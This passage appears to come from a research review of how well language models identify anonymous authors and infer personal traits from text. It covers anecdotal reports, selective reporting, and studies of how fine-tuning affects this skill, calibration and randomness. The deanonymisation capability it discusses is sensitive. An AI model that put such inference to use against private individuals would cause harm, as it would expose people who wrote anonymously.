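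The reasons that models give for their answers don't help much in explaining how they identified the author. Claude justified identifying Piper from her review of *To Be or Not to Be* by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film, which she doubts. ChatGPT claimed that her college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy for a living. She thinks the models pick up small habits of prose and make up the reasoning afterwards. In 2024, ChatGPT had placed one of Gwern's comments on LessWrong, though he could see nothing in it that pointed to the forum. He likewise suspected that the model had recognised him first and then worked out where he was likely to have posted. By the same reasoning, Claude's remarks about the open social web don't prove that it recognised Werdmüller by his subject.

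Masking names and organisations, or having the author write on an unfamiliar subject, is a better test than asking the model for its reasons. McArdle partly did this by editing the eulogy. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, but this is a much weaker test because a model could have memorised the passage and its author in training.

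How a model identifies an author matters little for deciding whether fine-tuning removed the skill, as long as the model didn't look the answer up, but it matters a lot for measuring damage. Fine-tuning might make a model worse at recognising prose rhythm without affecting its knowledge of who writes about social networks. A tester who used only texts on an author's favourite subjects would then see no damage.

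### Wrong names and unreported failures

Five of the assistants in Dynomight's test, half of the total, named Scott Alexander. If he had written the post, the tester might have credited all five with recognising his style. ChatGPT's correct identification of Alexander in 2024 is therefore weaker evidence of style recognition than it looks. Correct guesses of Gwern have a similar problem, since he has said that people notice how readily GPT-4's base model mentions him in any discussion of language models.

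Testing a model only on comments by one author can be misleading. Suppose a tester has 100 comments about language models, 5 of them by Gwern. A model names him for all 5, but also for 19 of the 95 comments by other people. A test on his comments alone would give a score of 100 percent, even though only 5 of the model's 24 "Gwern" answers are correct, or about 21 percent. To tell whether the model recognises his writing or just guesses his name often, the tester has to include similar texts by other writers and count how often the model names him for those.

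Piper's article contains one small check of this kind. She asked Claude who wrote some messages that a close friend, who has little writing online, had posted in a private chat channel. Claude guessed two other members of the channel, including Piper. On further passages it named other mutual friends, and it attributed a second friend's writing to yet another friend. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their friends. The wrong names suggest that the model recognised the circle of friends, but they also show that it sometimes names her as the author of texts she didn't write.

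One of her readers proposed another explanation for her results. The training data may include earlier occasions when Piper asked a model to guess an author, which could have made her name a likely answer to that question whenever the prose sounds roughly like hers. The failures of earlier versions don't rule this out, because later models have later training data. But this explanation can't account for Stevens or Kaufman, and Claude also readily named other people when they submitted their own work.

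Wrong guesses tend to fall on the same few well-known people who publish a lot. One user gave Claude a short piece about writing with AI and got a list of technology writers, with Dan Shipper as the closest match. The user thought that the listed writers had very different styles, and that Claude was going by subject and favouring prolific authors. Favouring prolific authors is reasonable for a model that has to guess, since they write more of the texts.

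People report successes more readily than failures. According to FlowingData, Piper had been using the question as a benchmark for new models, and Opus 4.7 was the first to return all the correct answers. Her article appeared only after that release. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists writing on the subject, and its 2026 entries include reports that Claude can identify the forum users Olli Järviniemi and Linch. If 200 people each try one text and Claude identifies 20 of them, those 20 have an alarming story to tell, while the other 180 have little reason to write anything.

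A few people have reported cases where a model failed to name the author. Justis Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, gave Claude a full published blog post that contained the title of his blog, and it still couldn't identify him. Another blogger, who has a lot of text online under two pseudonyms, wasn't identified either. He thought this was partly because he mostly writes replies, so his words are scattered among other people's. Kaufman reported four failures alongside three successes. Stevens reported that Opus 4.7 could name another forum member from a long extract of one of his posts but not from much shorter ones.

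Desai and colleagues avoided selective reporting by choosing their texts in advance and counting every answer. They used about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, which had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them without a list of candidates or access to the web. The successes of 2026 are therefore not just lucky guesses that people chose to publish. Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen, which is consistent with both Piper's success and Mills's failure.

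### Why comparing different models can't measure impairment

Gwern's 2024 tests come closest to comparing a base model with a tuned one, because they involved the same author and two OpenAI models. But GPT-4o is not a fine-tuned version of the GPT-4 base model. Both models also gave the right name, which could happen even if fine-tuning had caused a large loss. Suppose fine-tuning had cut the probability of "Gwern" from 92 to 60 percent. His name would still be the most likely answer, so a tester who always took the most likely answer would see no difference. A tester who drew one answer at random from each model would see two correct names 55 percent of the time.

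Testing a handful of texts wouldn't reveal such a drop either. With five comments and one sampled answer to each, we would expect four or five correct names if the probability of the right name were 92 percent, and three if it were 60 percent. The two counts could easily be the same by chance. Recording the probability of the right name, as janus did with the base model, would be much more sensitive, but companies seldom let outsiders see full probabilities for their chat models.

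Fine-tuned models also differ widely from one another. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that accuracy on the conference reviews ranged from 55.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 to 5.4 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All of the models tested had been fine-tuned, so differences in size, training data and the companies' methods are evidently enough to change the score tenfold. Those differences could account for the whole result when a base model from one company beats an assistant from another, as Llama 3.1 405B did in Dynomight's case.

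These reports can also hide a loss of ability from fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised five out of five texts by Piper, but its base model might have needed fewer words, or might have recognised her friends too. Recent assistants can also reason at length before they answer, and Piper's prompt for the film review told Claude that more reasoning would improve its performance. Desai and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps most with writers whom the model knows only slightly. A tuned model could therefore use reasoning to match its base model's score even if fine-tuning had made the knowledge harder to reach. Anthropic has not released the base model of Opus 4.7, so outsiders can't compare the two.

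## Measured tests of what models infer about authors

Researchers have also tested models on sets of hundreds of texts with known answers and compared the models' scores with chance. Such a test can show the effect of fine-tuning only if it includes both a base model and an assistant fine-tuned from it.

### Personal facts from dating profiles

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) is an early experiment on attribute inference. According to *Language Models Model Us* (2024), Staab and colleagues gave several models Reddit posts, compared the results with what human investigators could discover, and found that larger models consistently did better. That trend concerns model size, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning affects the skill.

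The same post reports eggsyntax's own test of GPT-3.5, a tuned chat model. The model read about 300 words by each person, taken from essays that users of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012. It then had to answer a question, such as whether the author was male or female, with one word from a fixed list, and eggsyntax recorded the probability of each permitted answer. This combination of forced choice and log-probabilities left the model little room to decline.

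| Attribute | Fixed guess: correct | GPT-3.5: correct | Fixed guess: Brier score | GPT-3.5: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The fixed guess gives every person the same probabilities, taken from the make-up of the population. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Here it runs from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one.

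Eggsyntax concluded that GPT-3.5 did no better than the fixed guess on age and sexuality. For age, that holds for the Brier score, but the model's accuracy was 13 points higher than the guess's. A model can be right more often and still have a worse Brier score if it is too confident. A model that gives 95 percent to every answer and is right 66 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0.62, and stating 66 percent each time would improve its score to 0.45. GPT-3.5 could evidently infer something about age but was too confident in its answers.

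Eggsyntax also rescaled the probabilities to match how often each answer was right, which lowered the Brier score for age from 0.53 to 0.31 and hardly changed the accuracy. The true gain was probably smaller, because well-calibrated guesses between two options can't score below about 0.33 if they are right 67 percent of the time.

Sexuality is a clearer failure, since always answering "straight" would have beaten the model. The 93 percent is probably too high for these profiles, because a fixed guess based on the national shares that eggsyntax cites would score 0.29 only if about 84 percent of the users were straight. A commenter on *Language Models Model Us* suggested that companies may train models heavily on this subject, "with unpredictable effects". If a company had trained GPT-3.5 not to assume that people are straight, the model might answer "straight" too rarely and still rank the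 profiles sensibly. The training would then have lowered its accuracy without removing information.

The same reader pointed to problems with the data. OKCupid's users were mostly young, which makes age harder to infer, and some may have falsely claimed to be under 30. The site's users and categories are also unusual, so the labels for sexuality may be noisy. Testing a base model on the same profiles would help separate these problems from the effects of fine-tuning, because noisy labels would lower the base model's scores too.

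Two checks make it unlikely that the result for gender comes mainly from words that reveal the writer's gender or from memorised profiles. When eggsyntax dropped profiles containing such words, accuracy fell only from 90 to 88 percent. On student essays published too recently to be in the training data, accuracy was 80 percent. Those essays were on set topics, which alone may explain the lower score.

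Eggsyntax found no clear difference between an old version of GPT-3.5 and a GPT-4 version from April 2024, which was surprising given the trend that Staab and colleagues had found. Perhaps 300 words don't contain much more information about these attributes than GPT-3.5 could already use. Or perhaps GPT-4's base model could infer more, but fine-tuning cancelled the gain. Both models were fine-tuned, so comparing them can't distinguish between these explanations. In a later review of the post, eggsyntax called for a replication on newer models and expected them to do much better.

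### A base model against chat models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) compared how well base models, chat models and people could tell which of two blog posts was written by a man. Each pair had one post by a man and one by a woman, taken from a corpus published in 2006, so guessing would be right half the time. Five human annotators labelled 100 test pairs and got 60 percent right, with a standard error of about 5 points.

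Wen and colleagues wanted to bring out the base model's ability without giving it any correct answers. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It gives each set of labels a score:

U = α · Σ log P(label of pair i | texts of pair i, all other labelled pairs) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model gives a high probability to each pair's label after being shown all the other labelled pairs as examples. The constant α sets how much this part counts. The labels contradict each other if they indicate post A when it comes first and post B when the order is reversed. Without the second part, the method could raise its score by giving every pair the same label.

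The search typically starts with eight randomly labelled pairs. At each step it takes another pair, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), so that it can recover from early mistakes. T shrinks as the search goes on.

With the resulting labels as examples, the base model reached 79.7 percent, almost the same as the 80.5 percent it reached with true labels. The method supplied no outside information about which posts were by men, so it can't have taught the model to tell which were. As expected, the method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule had no connection to the model's concept of a good poem.

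Wen and colleagues report that commercial chat models did not match this performance, and conclude that commercial post-training fails to make full use of what pretrained models can do. The comparison does not show that RLHF impairs the skill, because the base model had many examples in its prompt and the chat models had none. Without examples, the base model got only about 65 percent. Examples thus added about 15 points to its score, and they might have helped the chat models as well.

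The 65 percent figure also depends on details of the prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, repeated the test with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and got about 75 percent without examples in the prompt and 78 percent with correctly labelled ones. They aren't sure why their results differ but suspect the prompt format. The original prompts ended in a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so in training text a separate space mostly comes before a number. When a prompt about the capital of France ended in a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space slightly raised accuracy without examples.

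If small differences in set-up can change a base model's score by 10 points, a gap of that size between a base model and a chat model is not good evidence that fine-tuning did damage. The base model was also less accurate on the gender task when given randomly labelled examples than when given none.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original method's result on gender. They used the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, and the labels reached about 65 percent accuracy before falling to about 60. But a simpler procedure, which uses the model's own first answers as examples for a second round, matched the performance achieved with true labels. The base model's ability therefore seems well supported, even if the original method is less reliable than it looked.

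Another result from Wen and colleagues suggests that chat models keep much of this ability. They had GPT-4o label each training pair ten times, took the majority answer, and trained Llama on those labels, after which it reached 77.0 percent accuracy. That may be higher than GPT-4o's own accuracy, because a model trained on labels with scattered errors can become more accurate than the labels. But Llama would have learned little from labels close to random. Human annotators labeled only 53.8 percent of the training examples correctly, and prompting with their labels gave accuracy well below 77.0 percent.

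GPT-4o was not made from Llama, so none of this measures what fine-tuning did to either model. Meta publishes a tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. A researcher could use Wen and colleagues' task to test the effect of fine-tuning by giving that version and the base model the same pairs and labelled examples, in the format that works best for each model.

### Scoring authorship without asking a question

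*One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tests author identification without asking the model anything. It measures how much a sample of a candidate author's writing helps the model predict the text in question.

A tuned model first rewrites a candidate author's sample and the disputed text in plain, neutral language. The scoring model then receives four passages in order: the neutral version of the sample, the sample itself, the neutral version of the disputed text, and the disputed text. The score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the last passage. Since the neutral version already supplies most of the content, a high score suggests that the candidate's sample helped the model predict the style. The method repeats this for every sample by every candidate and picks the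 candidate with the highest average score.

Small differences per token add up over a text. If one candidate's sample raises the average log-probability per token by 0.02 more than another's, a 300-token text is about 400 times as likely given the first sample as given the second.

All the scoring models were base models. The table shows results for two sizes of Llama on texts from PAN, a series of text forensics competitions. The last column gives the best result from smaller models trained specifically to compare authors.

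| Texts | Candidates | Guessing | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate emails (2011) | 26 or 72 | 2% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 19.8% |
| Fan fiction (2018) | 5 to 20 | 8% | 52.2% | 70.5% | 62.7% |
| Fan fiction (2019) | 9 | 11% | 72.4% | 89.0% | 76.1% |

The 2018 stories are the best evidence that the models use style. The disputed stories are all set in one fictional world and the candidates' samples are set in others, so the models can't identify an author from shared characters and places. The larger Llama model was still right 70.5 percent of the time. Using a larger model didn't improve accuracy on the emails, which include erroneous messages and other noise.

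Miralles-González and colleagues also had models judge whether two texts were by the same person. The scores are macro-averaged F1 scores, meaning the average of one F1 score for matches and one for non-matches. The F1 score for matches combines the share of true matches a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are true. With a 24-billion-parameter base model from Mistral, the log-probability method averaged 74.9 percent over eleven sets of texts. Two methods that put the question to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model in words averaged 57.3 and 30.1 percent.

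The comparison shows that asking a model a question can badly understate what a model of its size can do, but it isn't entirely fair. The log-probability method used ten further texts for comparison and 2,000 training examples to choose the score at which it declared a match. The weaker prompting method scored 33.3 percent on one set, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time if half the pairs matched. Such a model may still give matching pairs a slightly higher probability of "yes", which a better cut-off would reveal. However, a cut-off chosen on one kind of text often works less well on another, and performance dropped especially sharply on one set of fan fiction.

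These results come from matching a text with samples in the prompt, so they don't show whether a model can recall an author's name. Because the method tests matching separately from recall, it is useful for identifying which part of the skill fine-tuning affects. A tuned model might still detect that two texts share a style but no longer connect that style with a person.

The study didn't use fine-tuned models for scoring, but the same code could run one. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce assistant-like prose, so it may assign lower probabilities to human writing overall. The method compares scores for the same disputed text, so if the tuned model predicts that text equally badly with every candidate's sample, the choice among candidates won't change. A drop in accuracy would mean that the samples had become less useful to the model for predicting the text.

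In the later review, eggsyntax proposes a closely related measure of how much easier a person's text becomes to predict as the model sees more of their other writing. It doesn't require candidate authors or labels for gender or age, and it would show whether a tuned model needs more text than its base model to learn the same amount about an author.

### What else could produce a high score

Miralles-González and colleagues' results show how much a text's topic can help. Some of their pairs came from Reddit discussions, which the competition's organisers had sorted into three sets with progressively fewer clues from the topic. On the 2024 sets, the 24-billion-parameter model's score fell from 84.4 to 80.0 and then to 68.7 percent. One specialised model's score fell from 79.8 percent on the easiest set to 58.0 percent on the hardest. If fine-tuning damaged only a model's ability to recognise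 style, a test on the easiest set might miss much of the damage.

*Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, that would deal with this by testing each text in several altered versions. The alterations include masking names and places, shuffling the sentences, standardising capitals and punctuation, and paraphrasing the text with a language model. The benchmark would also include writing by the same person in different genres, such as an email and an essay.

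Masking names and paraphrasing remove different clues, so a tester can infer which clues a model uses from which change lowers its score. Masking names should hardly affect a model that recognises sentence rhythm, but it should hurt one that relies on the mention of an employer. Paraphrasing should do the reverse, since it replaces most of the wording but keeps the subject. A drop after paraphrasing may therefore mean that the model had been using the author's style, and it doesn't show that the original result was spurious.

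Memorisation is a separate problem, because a model may have seen the test passage with the author's name attached. The blog corpus in Wen and colleagues' task had been public for almost two decades, so Llama may have been trained on some of the posts. New texts by recruited writers avoid this problem, but if the test asks the model to name the writers, they also have to be well represented in its training data.

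The design uses forced choice and log-probabilities to deal with models' reluctance to answer, and it would also check whether scores change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. In the discussion of eggsyntax's post, one reader suggested the less direct method of asking the model for a story whose main character has the same gender as the author. Eggsyntax suggested adding "This user is male" or "This user is female" after the text and seeing which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Neither method requires the model to state a judgement about a real person, so training against such judgements might not affect the result.

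Another reader remarked that companies usually rely on RLHF to make models refuse requests for personal information, but have also cleaned the pretraining data because users can easily undo the RLHF. Such cleaning would make a base model worse at recognising people before any fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the finished assistant might then blame RLHF for a weakness caused by the pretraining data.

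TruesightBench does not measure how readily a model volunteers its guesses in conversation, to keep ability separate from willingness. A study of fine-tuning has to measure both, because only the difference between them can reveal suppression.

### Comparing a base model with its own assistant

The most direct test would compare an open-weight base model with its fine-tuned version, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B. Both would try to identify who wrote a set of unpublished pieces on topics assigned by the researchers. The writers should all have earlier work widely available online, but they should range from famous to barely known, because fine-tuning may affect strong and weak knowledge differently. If the base model recognises everyone or no one, the experiment can't detect a loss.

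Both models would then face three tests on every text:

- In the free-answer test, the model says who wrote the text and may decline.
- In the forced-choice test, it picks from four names in shuffled order.
- In the log-probability test, the text ends with "Author:" and the researchers record the probability of each of the four names as the continuation.

Researchers should try several prompts on each model, including some in text-completion format, some in chat format and some with a few solved examples. They should choose each model's best prompt using a separate set of texts, so that luck on the test set doesn't favour either model.

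Testing both models on the same texts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the base model is right on 80 percent of 400 texts and the tuned model on 75 percent. If each model had been tested on a separate sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, too large to be confident of a drop. If they were tested on the same texts, and both were right or both wrong on 340, only the base model was right on 40, and only the tuned model was right on 20, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and a 5-point drop would be unlikely to be chance. Texts by the same person aren't fully independent, so 100 authors with four texts each would be much better than 10 authors with forty.

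The table gives the most likely explanation for several patterns of results, with the tuned model's scores compared with the base model's.

| Free answers | Forced choice | Log-probabilities | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Same | Same | The tuned model is reluctant to name people, and the skill is suppressed |
| Lower | Lower | Same | The tuned model still knows the author but can't use the knowledge well when it answers a question |
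| Higher | Higher | Same | Fine-tuning taught the model to answer questions and left its knowledge of authors unchanged |
| Lower | Same | Lower | The tuned model handles text completion badly, and log-probabilities alone would exaggerate the loss |
| Lower | Lower | Lower, above chance | The skill is impaired, unless a better prompt restores it |
| Near zero | Chance | Chance | The skill may be gone, but only a relearning test can support that |

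If fine-tuning lowers forced-choice accuracy but not the log-probability results, more prompts are worth trying, because the tuned model may only be failing to use the text when it has to answer with a letter.

Miralles-González and colleagues' method could serve as an additional test. If the tuned model names fewer authors but still matches texts to other samples by the same authors as well as before, fine-tuning has probably weakened the link between style and name. If it does worse on both, fine-tuning has more likely damaged how the model represents style.

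To tell whether human feedback caused a drop in accuracy between the base model and the finished assistant, researchers would need to run the same tests on copies of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. If forced-choice accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent after the supervised stage and then stayed there, the example dialogues used in that stage would be the likely cause, even if the model only began to decline such questions after preference tuning.

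## The same model before and after alignment training

In 2023, OpenAI published scores for GPT-4 from before and after RLHF, which companies rarely do for a commercial model. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the comparison avoids the main weakness of the reports about author naming, in which the base model and the assistant were usually different models. Researchers have since made similar comparisons on open-weight models. None of them covers author identification, but together their results on other skills show which kinds of ability fine-tuning tends to affect.

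### Exam scores and the alignment tax

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model averaged 74.0 percent. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The score fell from 67 to 58 percent on AP Calculus BC, an American school exam in advanced mathematics, and rose from 58 to 72 percent on AP Chemistry.

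The multiple-choice part of AP Calculus BC has 45 questions, so a drop of 9 points means four more wrong answers. If the base model got eight questions right that the tuned model missed, and the tuned model got four right that the base model missed, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 questions. A drop of four could therefore easily be chance, especially since this exam was picked from a long list. The average across exams covers far more questions and is good evidence that RLHF didn't cause a general loss of knowledge. But a multiple-choice exam is a forced-choice test, so these scores don't measure how often each model would have volunteered the right answer.

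Ouyang and colleagues had already found clearer losses in InstructGPT, which they called an alignment tax. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. One of the two remedies they tried was to increase β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even raising β to 100 times its usual value didn't fully restore the reading scores, and the model received much less reward.

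The other remedy worked better. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets how much weight the passages get. With this term, the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and its scores dropped much less on the other tests, although it still did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. Unlike the KL penalty, the pretraining passages can also protect skills that the reinforcement learning prompts don't exercise.

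This repair kept the model from losing the skill during training, so it doesn't show what happened to the skill in the version that did lose it. That version might have done just as well with solved examples in the prompt or after brief retraining.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), a later report on how the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained its assistant, describes smaller and odder losses. The model gave its name as ChatGLM after the supervised stage but called itself "an AI assistant" after RLHF. It also began to produce invalid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Hou and colleagues call this capability forgetting, and they suggest that the reward model may have missed such details or that the two stages used different kinds of data. They added a next-token loss on a small number of human-written examples of the affected tasks, much as OpenAI had done with pretraining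 text.

They don't report how often either error occurred, and they compare the supervised model with the RLHF model, so the comparison doesn't show what the supervised stage changed. "An AI assistant" is also a true answer. The model may have just learned to give the vaguer description, in which case it would probably still have answered "ChatGLM" if asked for its product name.

Their scores on AlignBench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 683 Chinese questions on a scale of 1 to 10, also rose in some areas and fell in others. Preference tuning with DPO raised the 6-billion-parameter model's overall score from 4.58 to 4.80 and its mathematics score from 2.71 to 3.41, but its score for advanced Chinese fell from 5.17 to 4.60. With either DPO or PPO, the 32-billion-parameter model's overall score rose and its professional knowledge score fell slightly, from 7.47 to 7.27.

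### Confidence

GPT-4's confidence changed far more than its exam scores after RLHF. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its expected calibration error rose from 0.7 to 7.4 points. To calculate this error, a tester groups a model's answers by confidence and finds the gap between the average confidence in each group and the share of answers that were right. If the model was 80 percent confident in a group and got 60 percent right, the gap is 20 points. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

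An early experiment on a smaller model complicates that result, which people often cite as a general law. *SuperHF* (2023) found that RLHF slightly improved the calibration of Meta's first LLaMA model, lowering its squared error from 0.0212 to 0.0162. Calibration got worse when the same kind of training started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

Recent measurements mostly agree with OpenAI's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight base models and their assistant versions on MMLU. It also tested each assistant without its chat format, on the same prompt as the base model, to separate the effect of training from that of the format.

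| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned, base model's prompt | Calibration error, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10 | 22 | 25 |

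Every assistant was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average. Removing the chat format reduced this increase by only 2.7 points, so most of it comes from changes to the weights.

Another change of prompt had a larger effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the assistants how likely an answer was to be right, and presented the answer either as the model's own or as the user's. The assistants were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. When the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", attributing the answer to the user lowered the calibration error by 9.8 points on average. The average gap between base and tuned models on that measure was about 19 points. When the models instead chose from phrases such as "low" and "very high", the reduction was 26 points. The effect varied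 a lot, and for Qwen3 4B the word-probability measure improved by only 0.2 points.

Poor calibration doesn't mean a model has lost knowledge. If it gives higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones, a tester can rescale the probabilities, as eggsyntax did with GPT-3.5's guesses about age. The problem is more serious if the model's confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because rescaling doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

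Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report such a loss on short-answer factual questions that were not multiple choice. They tested five base models and their assistant versions on 22,267 questions. In one check, they sampled several answers to each question and used the agreement among them as a sign of confidence. They scored this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC was 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the assistants, where guessing would give 0.50. In 68 percent of the assistants' most confident errors, repeated sampling kept giving the same false answer.

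Accuracy fell too, by about 9 points on average, with Mistral 7B dropping from 52.3 to 41.6 percent. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' multiple-choice test, accuracy had risen. The results may differ because recalling a name is harder than recognising it in a list, and fine-tuning may affect only the harder task. The scoring could also explain part of the drop, since a model that declines to answer an open question scores zero, and answers had to match a known form of the name exactly.

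Huang and colleagues also ran three of the assistants on the same prompts as the base models and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95 percent confidence.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, base model's prompt | Share of the increase removed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

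They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support a weaker claim. With the base model's prompt, the assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, but switching to that prompt removed 50 to 85 percent of the increase. The exact numbers need some caution because the study's main comparison gives different counts for the same models, such as 50 and 1,768 for Qwen3 8B. These counts cover only confident errors, so we can't tell from them whether the plain prompt also restored accuracy.

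The clearest sign of damage in this study comes from the assistant version of Mistral 7B, which Huang and colleagues trained with standard DPO and tested after each of several passes through the preference data. Accuracy fell from 47.6 percent after the first pass to 42.9 percent after the tenth. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, before falling to 2,137 after the tenth. The model and the questions stayed the same, so the training must have caused the decline. Standard DPO rewards making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, however large the difference already is. When Huang and colleagues capped that difference, accuracy stayed at 47.6 percent. Developers normally use far fewer than ten passes, and one pass did little harm, so this is stronger evidence that preference tuning can cause damage than that it usually does.

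*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found an effect in the opposite direction. Qwen3 assistants had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than their base models at every size and with all three measures of confidence. The Qwen3 models got worse in both of the other studies. Differences in the questions and measurement probably explain the disagreement. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored each model's confidence in all four options, including the ones it rejected.

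The base model isn't always better calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. It also compared the Mistral 7B base model with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that had both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and concluded that post-training can break calibration.

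Most such comparisons can't show which stage of training caused a decline. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, points out that Meta's assistants differ from their base models in instruction tuning, safety filtering and formatting as well as RLHF, and that Meta doesn't release the versions in between. The way answers are scored may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which favours models that guess.

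Current training recipes often make a model less well calibrated, but developers can avoid some of this loss. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tested label smoothing during supervised fine-tuning. This method sets the target probability for the next token in the example slightly below the usual 100 percent and spreads the remainder over other tokens. It reduced calibration error for every combination of model and training data, with little loss of accuracy.

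### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks have no single right answer and require a model to vary its responses. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four assistants built from it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe (supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning), and the fourth was Meta's assistant.

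In the first test, each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and 1,500 answers were collected. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The assistants preferred 7 much more strongly, and Meta's gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the assistants' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. People asked for a random number also favour 7, so the preference probably came from human text and grew during fine-tuning.

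West and Potts tried raising the sampling temperature for the 8-billion-parameter assistants, which makes them choose unlikely tokens more often, but this didn't close the gap. Even when the assistants' next-token distributions were at least as spread out as the base model's, their numbers were still less evenly distributed. Much of the added probability went to tokens that weren't valid numbers.

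Asking for ten random numbers at once helped more. All the models' totals became more even, and the three large Tülu assistants came closer to an even spread than the large base model. But the assistants achieved this by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 has about three repeats on average, and only one in 650 has none. For every assistant, the most common sequence had no repeats, while the base models most often produced three, as a random process would.

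West and Potts then had the models play two games in which predictable players lose. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the probability of each move the model could make and played whatever beat the most likely one. In hide and seek, the opponent searched whichever of seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

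| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu, supervised only | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu, with DPO added | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Meta's assistant | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

Because the Tülu assistants are successive versions of one model, the table also shows which training stages caused the losses. In hide and seek, supervised fine-tuning caused more than half of the drop between the base model and the full recipe, and DPO caused most of the rest. In rock paper scissors, DPO caused a larger drop than supervised fine-tuning. The final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, made little difference in three of the four columns.

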